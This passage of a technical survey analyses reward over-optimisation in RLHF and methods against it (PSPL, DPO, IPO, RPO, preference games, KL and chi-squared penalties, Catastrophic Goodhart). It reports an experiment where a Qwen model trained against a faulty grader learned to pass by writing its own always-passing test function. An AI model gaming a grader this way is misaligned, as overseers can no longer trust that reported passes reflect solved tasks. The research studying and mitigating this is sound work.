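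The other counterexample works even with a perfectly informed rater. Suppose there are ten possible replies, every offline comparison is between the same two, and PSPL gets one online round. However large N is, one more comparison can't show which of the eight untested replies is best, or whether any of them is better than the two already compared. But the bound still falls exponentially towards 0 as N grows.

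A weaker result in the appendix does hold. If the prior and the rater model are correct, the chance that a sampled policy is suboptimal never rises on average as data accumulate. In the example with three plans and β = 1, this chance is 62% before the comparison of asking with looking up. It becomes 63% if the rater prefers looking up and 50% if they prefer asking, which averages to 56%. The result doesn't show how quickly the chance falls or whether it reaches 0.

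### Results on two simulated tasks

The experiments don't rely on the theorem, so they could still show that PSPL works well. Agnihotri and colleagues tested the bootstrapped version on two standard tasks. In RiverSwim, an agent chooses between a small reward downstream and a larger one it can reach only by swimming against the current. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Simulated raters supplied all the comparisons.

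PSPL had lower regret than the two baselines, Dueling Posterior Sampling and Dueling RL. PSPL and Dueling Posterior Sampling both used 1,000 offline comparisons from a rater with λ = 50 and β = 10. Dueling RL used none, because its design doesn't specify how to use them. PSPL's advantage over Dueling RL could therefore come entirely from the extra data.

In further tests with five runs per setting, regret fell when the offline dataset was larger or the rater had a higher β or λ. This fits the model, but better data would be expected to help anyway. A more informative baseline would be PSPL with the same offline data but randomly chosen online comparisons. It would show whether posterior sampling chooses better comparisons, but Agnihotri and colleagues don't report it. Their appendix gives training settings on both tasks for DPO and IPO, which train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons,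 but the main text doesn't list them among the baselines or discuss their results.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested PSPL with a wrong model of its rater. They used a rater who always picked the trajectory with the higher personal score, instead of sometimes making careless choices, and gave PSPL incorrect values of β and λ. Its regret rose as the values became less accurate, but it still beat both baselines.

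The test of incorrect λ values used an offline rater with a true λ of 1,000, so the rater's scores were almost exactly right. Distrusting such a rater mainly wastes information. Trusting a rater with a low λ is more dangerous, because PSPL would become confident in mistaken preferences. The test couldn't measure how much damage this does because its rater was so reliable.

### Images chosen and graded by the same scores

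The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human comparisons between images generated from written prompts. The image generator starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues treat these steps as a trajectory. The state is the prompt and the unfinished image, and the action is the noise to remove.

They used 50,000 human comparisons as offline data. For the online rounds, an automatic rater replaced people. It scored each image with

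$$r=0.7\times\text{ImageReward}+0.3\times\text{Aesthetic score}$$

and always preferred the higher-scoring image. Both components are learned models. ImageReward predicts which images people will prefer for a prompt, and the other model predicts how attractive an image looks.

The experiment trained on images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 100,000 episodes for each group of similar prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues then graded the final policies with the same formula for r, averaged over ten attempts. PSPL's images scored higher than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling in the examples shown, over five runs. Average training times were similar, at 3.73 hours for PSPL and 3.52 for Dueling Posterior Sampling. Dueling RL required too much computation to run.

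This test can't rule out over-optimisation, because it used the same learned scores to pick winners during training and to grade the results afterwards. Suppose ImageReward scores bright colours too highly. PSPL would win comparisons by making brighter images and then get a better grade for them, even if people liked them less. No people judged the finished images. Agnihotri and colleagues report only final scores, not a curve, so the results don't show whether r itself fell after an earlier peak.

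The features in this experiment were also unusually limited. Each step has three: the match between the finished image and the prompt, the size of the noise removed, and the fraction of the 50 steps completed. These fractions add up to 25.5 for every image, so they cancel out of every comparison. The paper's linear reward model can therefore distinguish images only by how well they match the prompt and by the total amount of noise removed. The experiment itself used a neural network that predicts the noise to remove, so its results are only loosely related to the algorithm in the theorem.

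### Is PSPL harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF?

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, RLHF's dependence on learned reward models leaves it open to reward hacking, and preference-based reinforcement learning is a more robust alternative. Another version contains the narrower claim that preferences are more robust than *handcrafted* reward models. The evidence that people's comparisons can work better than a measure such as ROUGE supports this narrower claim.

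The broader claim is hard to accept for PSPL, which also learns a reward model. It represents the reward by a distribution over weights instead of a single best fit, but in each round it draws one set of weights and finds the policy that maximises the resulting reward. It uses neither a KL penalty nor pessimism. If the features leave out something important, such as whether a tax answer is correct, every reward that PSPL samples leaves it out too.

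Keeping a distribution over rewards helps with errors that come from limited data. If a sampled reward overrates a reply, PSPL may try that reply in a comparison and lower its estimated reward after it loses. This correction works only if the rater can recognise the fault. A rater who prefers confident wrong answers would strengthen the error.

The final random draw can also undo some of the benefit. Suppose one reply has a known reward of 0.9, and 20 untested replies have independent rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 98% of sampled worlds, at least one untested reply has a reward above 0.9, so PSPL would output an untested reply whose expected true reward is 0. A high sampled reward is a good reason to test a reply during training, but using it to choose the final policy causes the same problem as a reward model that overrates unfamiliar responses. Choosing the reply with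 the highest average reward across the posterior would avoid this.

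## Does training without a separate reward model avoid the problem?

PSPL still learns a reward and then looks for the policy that maximises it. Other methods train the policy directly on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best known of these, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), from the usual KL-penalised objective. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but its policy contains a reward estimate fitted to the same comparisons, and over-optimisation still occurs.

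### How a policy can act as a reward model

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, described earlier, for a reward r:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

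$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives DPO's loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

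In the earlier example with β = 1, the optimal policy raised the better reply's share from 50% to 73%. So h is about 1, which matches the gap between the two replies' rewards.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the *implicit reward*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent every reward function that Bradley–Terry comparisons can distinguish. If developers carried out both stages of ordinary RLHF perfectly, with an equally flexible reward model, they would get the same policy as DPO, and any errors in the fitted reward would affect both.

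### When every rater agrees

Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO still relies on replacing pairwise preferences with a score for each response. This causes trouble when raters always choose the same reply, because the implicit reward gap then grows without limit and weakens the KL penalty (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The loss keeps falling as the rejected reply's probability approaches 0, whatever the value of β.

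Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so nearly every pair looks unanimous. Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in principle, but in practice a reward model rarely fits an infinite reward gap between the two options in a pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

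Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance of beating a response from a fixed policy μ, minus a KL penalty. This leads to a squared loss:

$$\text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The loss has a finite target, so it rises again if the policy separates the two replies too far. The table shows how much each method would multiply the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one if training reached the optimum. It assumes β = 0.1 and repeated comparisons of just these two replies.

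| Raters who prefer the first reply | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% | about 21,000 | 10 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | about 10²⁰ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The same β means different things in the two methods because IPO's objective uses win rates instead of rewards. The last row shows the important difference.

A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target for every labelled pair, which strengthens the training signal for nearly equal replies and weakens it for clearly different ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach the target and still rank the pair in the wrong order. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected reply as the preferred one, multiplying the odds in favour of the preferred reply by 148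 still leaves the rejected reply about seven times as likely.

### The same rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods avoid over-optimisation. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once a pair's margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, giving 63 combinations. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts held out from training with the summaries in the dataset.

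With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. DPO and SLiC also showed this pattern when the researchers trained Gemma2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL, fitted the Pythia win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula. Each win rate also has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, because the experiment used only 256 posts.

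IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and usually stayed closer to the reference policy. IPO models with 6.9 billion parameters showed little or no decline in quality, while 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately with every method. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to when quality peaked, but they varied it separately from the size of the reward model. A larger DPO policy also provides a larger implicit reward model, which may explain the different result.

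Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, but quality still rose and then fell. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but it may have made over-optimisation worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

The implicit reward's accuracy was also a poor guide to quality. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates.

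GPT-4 supplied all the final judgements, so these results don't show exactly where the peaks would be with human raters. The largest model was also small by current standards, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues say larger models need further study.

### Why the loss leaves unseen responses free

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the compared responses, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy, so it doesn't determine how much total probability those responses receive.

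*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison, the rater prefers *a* to *b*. The table adds two possible policies that each make *a* ten times as likely as *b*.

| | a | b | c | True reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 | 0 |
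| One trained policy | 81.8% | 8.2% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.35 nats |
| Another trained policy | 4.5% | 0.45% | 95.05% | 0.05 | 2.0 nats |

The trained policies have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. In the last row, c has a higher implicit reward than a, although no rater has judged c. This resembles the mistake in Gans's example, where the reward model overrated the rare response C. There, optimisation then had to increase C's probability, whereas in DPO the implicit reward and the probability change together.

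IPO doesn't remove this freedom. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss limits the ratio within each pair of responses but not each response's distance from the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that when the data don't cover every response, a policy can minimise this loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

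A bad solution can therefore have a low loss, but whether training reaches it depends on how the network generalises from the compared responses to others. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on a small decision tree with three choices at each branch. They trained a recurrent network on three example paths, then on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison. Repeated DPO runs gave different results, as expected when many solutions have the same loss.

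DPO training also often makes preferred responses less likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues regard this as a consequence of over-optimisation, but some decrease is normal and doesn't by itself show that training has gone too far. If the reference policy already matches the distribution of preferred responses, their average log probability must fall when training moves the policy away from the reference. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, summaries first improved as this average fell, and became worse only after it had fallen further.

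### Why copying good responses can act as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues' method, Regularized Preference Optimisation (RPO), adds a supervised loss that rewards the policy for writing responses from a baseline policy π_base. In their experiments, these are the preferred responses in the dataset:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

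The extra term distinguishes the two policies in the table. The average of −log π(a) is 0.2 for the better one and 3.1 for the worse one, so any positive η favours the better policy.

They derive this loss from a form of pessimism. Their starting point is to choose the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward, which minimises

$$\text{fitting loss}(r)+\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]\big)$$

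A reward can make the policy look bad only if it doesn't fit the comparisons too poorly. FREEHAND instead uses a fixed cutoff. Liu, Lu and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from the policy's value. For a fixed reward, the best policy then has the closed form used by DPO, and its penalised value is β log Z. Subtracting the reward of a baseline response y leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

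The reference probability doesn't change during training, so minimising this expression is the same as minimising the supervised loss.

This guarantees that the learned policy's shortfall in true reward, relative to any policy that the comparisons cover well, shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that the order of the two optimisations can be swapped. A convex set of rewards meets this last condition, but the set that a particular neural network can represent may not.

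To test RPO, Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other, with 150 examples each. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result alone is clearly different from an even split. RPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

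Preferred responses stayed more likely under RPO than under DPO, but the added loss directly encourages that. The experiments didn't measure quality over a wide range of KL values, so they don't show whether RPO prevents the eventual decline in quality.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A reward model can also fail when no single set of scores fits people's preferences. Suppose three raters judge tax replies A, B and C. One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

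Under Bradley–Terry, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three replies the same score. A policy that always gives A looks as good as any other, yet it loses two-thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always gives C.

IPO doesn't need a score for each reply, but its result depends on μ, the fixed policy that generates the replies used for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in IPO's objective. If μ gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, the expected win rates are 57% for A, 50% for B and 43% for C. With a weak KL penalty, IPO would almost always choose A, even though most raters prefer C to A.

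Learning can instead be set up as a game between two policies:

$$\pi^\star=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The solution is sometimes called a *von Neumann winner*, and it wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. In the example, it gives each reply a third of the time. If people's preferences follow a single reward, the solution is to always give the highest-reward reply, so allowing for cycles doesn't change the ideal policy.

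Munos and colleagues developed this approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is equivalent to an online version of IPO, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Swamy and colleagues use self-play, where one policy produces several trajectories and each earns a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. Lang and colleagues' algorithm for whole conversations is also a form of self-play.

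These methods avoid forcing cyclic preferences into a single score, but they usually train a preference model to judge most of the games. This model can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, just as a reward model can. The game also doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If 60% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to every alternative, the winning policy always gives that answer.

### Asking whether each change helped

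Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid fitting a reward or preference model at all. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the original and changed policies to produce N pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask M raters to compare each pair, and convert the changed policy's share of wins into a reward gap.
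4. Average the gaps, then move the policy in that direction if the average is positive or the opposite way if it is negative.

Suppose a change to a tax agent's policy makes the agent more likely to ask about residency. In one pair of runs, 73 of 100 raters prefer the changed policy's run, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. In another pair, 38 of 100 prefer the changed policy's run, for a gap of about −0.5. The average gap is about 0.25, so the algorithm makes the agent somewhat more likely to ask.

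Raters judge what the current policy does, so the policy can't drift towards an unfamiliar behaviour just because an old reward model overrates it. The method also works when outcomes depend on chance, where DPO's derivation can fail. Suppose two runs contain identical choices, but one ends better by luck. The policy gives those choices the same probabilities in both, so DPO predicts that raters will be evenly split, although they may clearly prefer the lucky run. This problem doesn't arise for single responses, but it can in conversations, where users' replies are unpredictable.

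Zhang and Ying tested their method on a 5-by-5 grid where each move had a 40% chance of being reversed. The simulated raters' preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Ying's method | 1.94 |
| Version that changes a few parameters at a time | 1.91 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 |
| DPO with new comparisons during training | 1.71 |
| Ordinary DPO | −4.13 |

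Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the advantage over PPO is small. Ordinary DPO did far worse, but Zhang and Ying note that staying close to a poor reference policy may also have held it back.

The method used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judgements of each pair for every update, a total of a million judgements, which is close to the upper limit for InstructGPT's entire comparison dataset. In a test with a different preference rule, reducing the number of raters to 100 had little effect on the final return but made training less stable.

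The theoretical bound on the number of judgements is also very high, growing as d⁸, where d is the number of policy parameters. Even with that many judgements, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes to the policy no longer help much, which may be well short of the best policy. As with P2R, the method also requires knowing the rule that converts win rates into reward gaps.

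### Which errors remain

The table separates errors caused by limited data from errors caused by a wrong preference model. No method removes raters' systematic mistakes, because all of them use the raters' judgements as the standard of success.

| Method | Errors on unfamiliar responses | Assumption about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The loss doesn't control them | Bradley–Terry |
| IPO | Limits the margin within each pair, but not the total probability of unseen responses | No single score needed, but the result depends on the opponents |
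| RPO | Favours responses in the data; its guarantee needs good coverage | Bradley–Terry |
| Preference games | Depend on how well the learned preference model generalises | Allows cycles |
| Zhang and Ying's method | Raters can correct them as they appear, at a high cost in judgements | The rule linking reward gaps to choices is known |

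## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point help?

Ordinary RLHF and DPO both use a KL penalty to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model may score unreliably. The penalty for each response is β log(π/π_ref). If the policy becomes ten times as likely to give a response, the penalty rises by 2.3β, whether raters have judged thousands of similar responses or none.

The penalty therefore protects against reward model errors only if the responses it scores inaccurately are ones that the reference policy rarely writes. This is often roughly true, because most comparisons are between responses from the reference policy or similar models. But suppose raters wrongly prefer confident answers, and the reference policy gives such answers 30% of the time. Always giving confident answers incurs a penalty of only 1.2 nats. Always asking a clarifying question, which the reference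 policy does 2% of the time, incurs a penalty of 3.9 nats, even if raters have compared many clarifying questions from another model and liked them.

The penalty is also weak when β is small. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a policy that always gives a response the starting policy would give one time in a million loses only 0.28 points of reward.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. Gold score plotted against KL followed the same curve in all the runs. A stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

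At a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised runs, but their gold scores weren't measurably higher. One possible reason is that the exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same KL, and part of that score comes from the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

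If the penalty only sets the stopping point, early stopping is more practical because a developer can save many versions of the policy during one run and ask raters to compare them, while testing another β takes another run.

A more recent experiment shows that a KL penalty can stop exploitation completely and still be a poor solution. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could get full marks by defining its own test function that always passed. The table averages their results over four system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message).

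| Training | Exploited the grader | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| With a KL penalty only when there is no system prompt | under 0.1% | 44.2% |

The standard penalty removed the exploit but also most of the improvement in accuracy. In the last row, Zhao and colleagues trained the model with a system prompt that called it an expert programmer, but penalised only changes in how it answered without a system prompt. This left the model freer to learn the task, and it still almost never used the exploit. They suggest that the penalty makes the exploit less likely to appear during training, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

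The accuracy results are less certain than the exploit results. Under one prompt, unpenalised training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the margin of error was 6.3 points. The task also suits a KL penalty unusually well, because the untrained model never used the exploit. A learned reward model's errors may instead favour things the starting policy already does, such as writing long answers.

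### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

A small KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't guarantee a similar average reward. A reward distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

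Suppose the reference policy writes an extreme output with probability q, and a new policy writes it with a larger but still small probability α. Otherwise, the new policy behaves like the reference policy. The KL divergence is then approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

If the output's reward is t, choosing α = 10/t raises the average reward by about 10. The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light tail, where q = e^(−t).

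| Reward of the extreme output | Share of responses moved to it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points of proxy reward each time, but the KL approaches 0. If the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.0001% of responses changes its average by at most 0.000001. A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because a more extreme output can make the penalty as small as we like.

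With light tails, a small KL allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches 0. The reason is that the optimal policy weights each response by

$$e^{(r+z)/\beta}=e^{r/\beta}\,e^{z/\beta}$$

where r is true reward and z is the error. When the two are independent, the second factor doesn't change how the policy selects for r.

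To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

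They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it for 1% of responses would raise the average score by only 0.026 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Best-of-n could draw about 1.7 million drafts for the same KL.

This is reassuring evidence about two reward models, but no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. However, even if a catastrophic policy exists, training may not find it, because many other policies also have high scores.

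Keeping rewards within fixed limits prevents this extreme failure, but not ordinary over-optimisation. Over-optimisation still occurs in Gans's example, where every score lies between 0.48 and 0.64, because the errors favour the worst response. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence between errors and quality explains why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Fixed limits can also distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

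### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL treats extreme outputs so leniently because it uses the logarithm of π/π_ref. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

In the heavy-tail table, the chi-squared divergence grows from about 100,000 in the first row to about a billion in the last as the output becomes more extreme, while KL shrinks.

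Chi-squared also limits how much reward errors can mislead a policy. Let e be the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e)}$$

If errors on the reference policy's responses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the new policy's average error can differ from the reference policy's by at most 0.2. The bound requires finite variance, which the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions don't have.

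*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to modify DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces the log ratio log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and limits the difference in this term between two responses. This corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 + R/β, versus e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

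In one of their examples, a reference policy has a 50% chance of giving an ordinary reply worth 0.5. It also has two rare replies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with a probability of 0.05%. The remaining replies are worth 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare reply, and the reward model may then confuse the two. The table shows what happens if it does.

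| β | Share of the worthless rare reply, KL | True reward, KL | Share of the worthless rare reply, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.00 | 4.9% | 0.48 |

The reference policy's true reward is 0.25. A well-chosen KL penalty works nearly as well as the combined penalty, but reducing β from 0.15 to 0.05 ruins the policy. The combined penalty works across a wide range of values.

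Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any policy π* is, up to a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between π* and the reference policy. As with the pessimistic methods discussed earlier, the data need to cover only the policy we want to match. Getting this rate requires choosing β to suit that policy's coverage, which developers don't know. A β chosen without knowing it still gives a guarantee, but with C in place of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that RPO's guarantee can fail without its convexity assumption. They further prove that if preferences can be cyclic, no algorithm can rely on coverage of the best policy alone.

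They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO made poor training settings much less damaging, but its best result was barely better than DPO's, and the difference was within the margin of error. Its win rate also fell after four passes at the larger β. DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass, so stopping it there might have narrowed the gap further. Part of χPO's advantage may also come from a stronger penalty overall, since it stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β.

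### Penalising where an agent goes

An agent can change one action and then spend the rest of its run in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a tax agent opens a payment system at its first step in 1% of runs, and training raises this to 50%. The KL for that choice is 1.6 nats. If the agent otherwise acts as the reference policy would, the KL averages only 0.016 nats per step over a 100-step run, even though the agent now spends about half its time in states where it used to spend 1%.

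*Correlated Proxies* uses chi-squared divergence to penalise differences between the agent and the base policy in how often they visit each state and take each action there. The agent can't calculate these frequencies directly, so a second network estimates the divergence by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's.

The required strength of the penalty depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives it as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward gives

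$$\text{gain in true reward}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where each gain is relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations under that policy.

In Gans's example, ρ is 0.88. Always giving response A raises the score by 0.97 standard deviations, and the penalty is 0.49, so the bound guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.086. The actual rise is 0.157. Always giving C raises the score by 1.25 standard deviations, but the penalty is 3.35, so the penalised objective correctly rules it out. However, developers must estimate ρ from raters' judgements, which may share the reward model's mistakes.

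*Correlated Proxies* tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF. The paper reports that penalising changes in visits improved true reward in every setting, and that chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. For single responses, penalising changes in visits is the same as penalising changes in actions, so the RLHF result can support only the change from KL to chi-squared. Kwa and colleagues point out that penalising changes in visits with KL wouldn't solve the heavy-tail problem.

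### Limiting each reward separately

Developers who train on several reward signals can also cap the score from each one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) estimate the score at which each reward model stops being a useful guide, and train the policy not to exceed it. The weight on each reward changes during training, so a tax assistant might earn points for detail only until its answers are detailed enough.

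Moskovitz and colleagues found that these thresholds depend on how the reward models correlate with one another, so measuring each model's threshold separately may give the wrong values. They report better evaluation results with the constraints. But finding the thresholds requires an independent measure of quality, as does choosing β.

### Best-of-n without always choosing the highest score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a chi-squared penalty to best-of-n. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring draft, their method accepts each draft with a probability proportional to

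$$w(y)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where λ makes the average weight equal to 1. They prove that the method's performance doesn't get worse as the number of drafts increases.

In Gans's example with β = 0.07, the weights for A, B and C are about 1.95, 0 and 2.24. C has the highest weight, but it makes up only 2% of the drafts, so the method chooses it 4.5% of the time. True quality is 0.878, compared with a peak of 0.844 for ordinary best-of-n. Adding more drafts only brings true quality closer to 0.878.

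The method works here because the reference policy rarely produces C. If it produced C 49% of the time and B 2%, the same rule would raise C to 57% and lower true quality from 0.649 to 0.615.

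## Can the reward model be made harder to exploit?

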